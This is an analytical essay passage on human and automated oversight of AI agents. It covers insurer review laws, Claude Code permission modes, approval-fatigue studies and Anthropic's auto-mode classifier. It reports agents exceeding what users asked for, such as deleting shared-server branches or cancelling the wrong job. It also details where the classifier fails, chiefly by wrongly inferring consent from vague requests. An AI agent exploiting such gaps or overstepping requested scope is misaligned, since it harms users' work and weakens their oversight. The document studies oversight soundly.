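The comparison is imperfect because a pilot in an emergency has seconds to respond, whereas a medical director can object to the process or refuse to sign, though they might lose their job. The patients have also sued the insurers rather than the individual doctors, which directs responsibility towards the organisations that designed the process. Doctors who sign without looking still bear some responsibility, but disciplining them would do little good if their replacements had the same workload.

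### California's SB 1120 and similar rules

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant area, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any software an insurer uses in its reviews must not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients.

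SB 1120 covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx isn't an algorithm. California already required a competent physician to make denials of this kind, and the patients suing Cigna accuse it of violating that older rule. The new law's most useful addition is probably its list of what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who signs without seeing the patient's history might appear to satisfy a rule that only specifies who must make the decision, but would clearly break SB 1120.

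SB 1120 probably wouldn't have helped the patients in the nH Predict case, even in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. But federal rules that took effect in 2024 require those plans to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. The government has explained that a plan may use an algorithm to assist, but can't end a patient's coverage just because the predicted length of stay has run out.

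Other states are following California. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law firm Reed Smith notes that more states are proposing restrictions, which may affect algorithms insurers have used for years.

There is little public evidence yet on whether these laws have changed how doctors review claims. A fall in denials after SB 1120 wouldn't show that they had, since insurers might have stopped challenging some cheap claims. SB 1120 sets no minimum reviewing time and doesn't require insurers to publish override rates. It lets regulators inspect the software. To find out whether doctors are using their own judgement, regulators would also need to check which files the doctors opened and have independent clinicians review a random sample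 of the denials.

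## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents write and change software on a programmer's computer, and many ask for approval before running a command or editing a file. The programmer is better placed to review these requests than an insurer's medical director, because the files are at hand, nobody sets a quota, and a wrong approval can ruin the programmer's own work. But a new prompt may appear every few seconds. In an experiment for the AI company Anthropic, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic published that result when it replaced the user with an automated classifier as the default approver in its coding agent, Claude Code.

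### From asking every time to never asking

Users of Claude Code can choose how much it does without their approval. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes six settings:

| Mode | What normally runs without the user's approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also file edits, moves and deletions inside the project folder |
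| Plan | Research only, until the user approves a written plan |
| Auto | Whatever a classifier doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Harmless or pre-approved actions; the program refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

In Manual mode, a prompt shows the proposed command, such as Anthropic's example "npm test", which runs a project's tests. The user can approve the command once, approve it and all later commands of the same form, switch to auto mode, or refuse. The command doesn't run until the user answers, so the prompt is a true authorisation gate.

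When a user approves later commands in advance, Claude Code creates a rule that it applies in every future session on the same project. Approving "npm test" this way gives up little control, but approving every command that begins with "python" gives up almost all of it, because a Python program can delete files, send data elsewhere or start other programs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python. If those are shares of all command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote one that allows almost any command. 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

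Some of these users are being sensible. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, where the agent can't reach anything valuable, and a programmer working in one gives up little protection by turning the prompts off. For everyone else, bypassed sessions limit how many dangerous commands human approval can stop. If users caught 60% of dangerous commands when prompted, and dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, users would catch at most 45% overall.

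*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. For example, one prompt showed only "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command whose effects depend on a script that the prompt didn't display.

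### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention in people who have to approve one request after another. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

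In the same survey, however, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, and the true rates of careful reading are probably lower.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave in March. This high approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9%. As with Utah's prescription trial, planting an error is a better way to test whether reviewers are paying attention.

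### The swapped prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

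The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In a gate facing 10 such commands,

10 × (1 − 0.136) = 8.6 would pass a person, and 10 × (1 − 0.89) = 1.1 would pass the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to get through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared, fatigue would explain only part of the decline.

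Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

A person would add little as a second check, as the right-hand column shows. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the user would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the user would still have had to answer almost every prompt.

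### Why the true figure could be higher

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can run it longer without interruption. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, Vorwerck (2026) says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial incentive to remove human review. That doesn't make the experiment wrong, but the 89% would overstate the classifier's performance if the test commands closely resembled the kinds it has instructions to block.

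The testers also had no project at stake. Someone who knows that a computer exists only for a study may approve a command to erase it even while paying attention, because it holds nothing of value. Salerno and colleagues' results support this objection: 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and real users probably see dangerous commands less often than the testers did.

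So 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for programmers guarding their own work, but they would have to catch more than six times that share of dangerous commands to match the classifier. The developer Simon Willison found the general result believable. In his comment on the announcement, also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier would still have allowed 11% of the commands.

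People did far better in an independent experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. One of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people may have found helpful. Without it, the share blocked was about two-thirds.

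Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. People had only 18 prompts to answer and spent about eight seconds on each. An unrequested lounge pass is also easier to recognise than a destructive command in the middle of a technical task. The two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that the low catch rate in Anthropic's study doesn't reflect a fixed limit on human attention.

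Letting people set their own rules in advance didn't help. A third group of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

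### Harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also collected real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had requested the action and rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage about as severe as deleting records from a live database.

Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike in the experiment, the damage was to real projects. But the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 20 of them with serious harm. If the systems caught all the harmful sessions and flagged 320 manual sessions and 830 auto sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%,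 though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval because their work was dangerous. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. Sessions like his would make manual approval look worse, because mistakes on live infrastructure can do more damage. Auto mode could also look worse than it is if its sessions run longer, since each would have more opportunities to go wrong. The comparison therefore adds only modest support to the experiment's findings.

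### Approving a plan or approving each step

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a proposal, which the user accepts or rejects before the agent edits anything. The user makes one decision, described in ordinary language, about something they care about, rather than dozens about technical details.

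The two percentages measure different things. The button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change. Many of the 39% are probably requests for a different design, not cases where the user spotted a danger. People who use plan mode have also chosen to be consulted. And at a 3% refusal rate, a task with 50 prompts would produce an average of 1.5 refusals, compared with 0.39 for a single plan. Users may intervene more often in total when they approve each step, although they think less about each decision.

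Reviewing plans and reviewing individual commands can also each reveal mistakes that the other hides. Anthropic's log of incidents includes an example of each. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project. The agent searched the shared server and tried to delete the branches there, though the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. A plan that mentioned the shared server would have exposed the misunderstanding. In the other, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name. A plan to cancel the user's job would have looked correct, and a reviewer could have caught the mistake only by reading the command and checking whose job it would cancel.

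*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action by itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. A prompt for the job cancellation could show the owner's name beside the job number.

Fewer prompts could be safer, even if some dangerous actions never reach a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* reached this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing any people. Suppose a session has 200 actions and four are dangerous. A user who has to approve all 200 and catches 8% of the dangerous ones stops an average of 0.32 dangerous actions. If the program asks only about the 20 actions it judges riskiest, and these include three of the four dangerous ones, a user who catches 17% of those three stops an average of 0.51. The gain depends on choosing the right 20, so an automatic system has to judge risk before the user sees anything.

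Plan approval can be combined with checks on each step. When users accept a plan in Claude Code, the first option is normally to let the agent carry it out in auto mode, with the classifier checking the commands. The user judges the aim and general approach, and the classifier checks the details. Users can also step in while the agent works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

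### The classifier as default approver

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions for individual and team subscribers. It later did the same for business customers and for people who use Claude through other cloud providers. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that have set up Claude Code for American health-privacy rules. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also switch to auto mode by default.

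Most actions don't go through the classifier, a separate language model that checks riskier commands. Claude Code reads files and edits those in the project folder without this check, because users can usually undo such edits. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion of stored data, changes to live systems and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

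In the version that Anthropic described in March, a fast first stage blocked anything that looked suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsidered those cases. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But among 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. That set is small, but it is still a useful check on the 89%, because the actions came from ordinary work and weren't chosen to be clearly dangerous.

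In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Independent tests reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness. The classifier approved 16 of 24 actions outside the intended scope when requests were vague, but only two of the same 24 when requests spelled out the scope.

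A person who wrote the request knows what it meant and doesn't have to infer consent, as a classifier does. This helps only if the person reads the permission prompt. Users can keep most of this advantage with a classifier by stating limits at the start. If a user tells the agent to wait for a review before releasing new software, the classifier should block the release until the user lifts the condition. A fixed rule is more reliable, because the message that set the limit may drop out of a long session.

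Once the classifier decides, most actions do not need human approval. This resembles the guardrail proposed for Scientist AI, except that the classifier is an ordinary language model that has not been specially trained to be an honest predictor. It also comes from the same company as the agent, so both may misread a request in the same way.

### When the program turns back to the user

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses, and the user has to approve an action before it resumes. When the classifier blocks an action wrongly, the agent usually only has to try again, and users see far fewer prompts than before.

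Those few prompts deserve more attention because the classifier has just flagged problems several times. The user may see the interruption as a sign of danger or as a nuisance to dismiss. Yan's experiment gives some reason to worry. In one group, a model screened the 18 actions and referred 10 to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Blocking all 10 would have stopped the seven, but also three actions that the task required. However, participants saw a neutral description of each action, and a clear explanation of why the model had flagged it might have changed their answers.

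Anthropic still advises users of auto mode to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. In March it warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of such systems. Some customers also require human review for other actions. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks the comments Claude writes on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

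This advice is consistent with the experiment only if the reviewer does more than click to approve, because even early in a session, testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. An engineer about to change a live database could read the whole plan, try it on a copy and confirm which records each command would affect. These checks are practical for one or two commands in a working day, but not for every command. The engineer could also make a backup first, in case both the review and the classifier fail.
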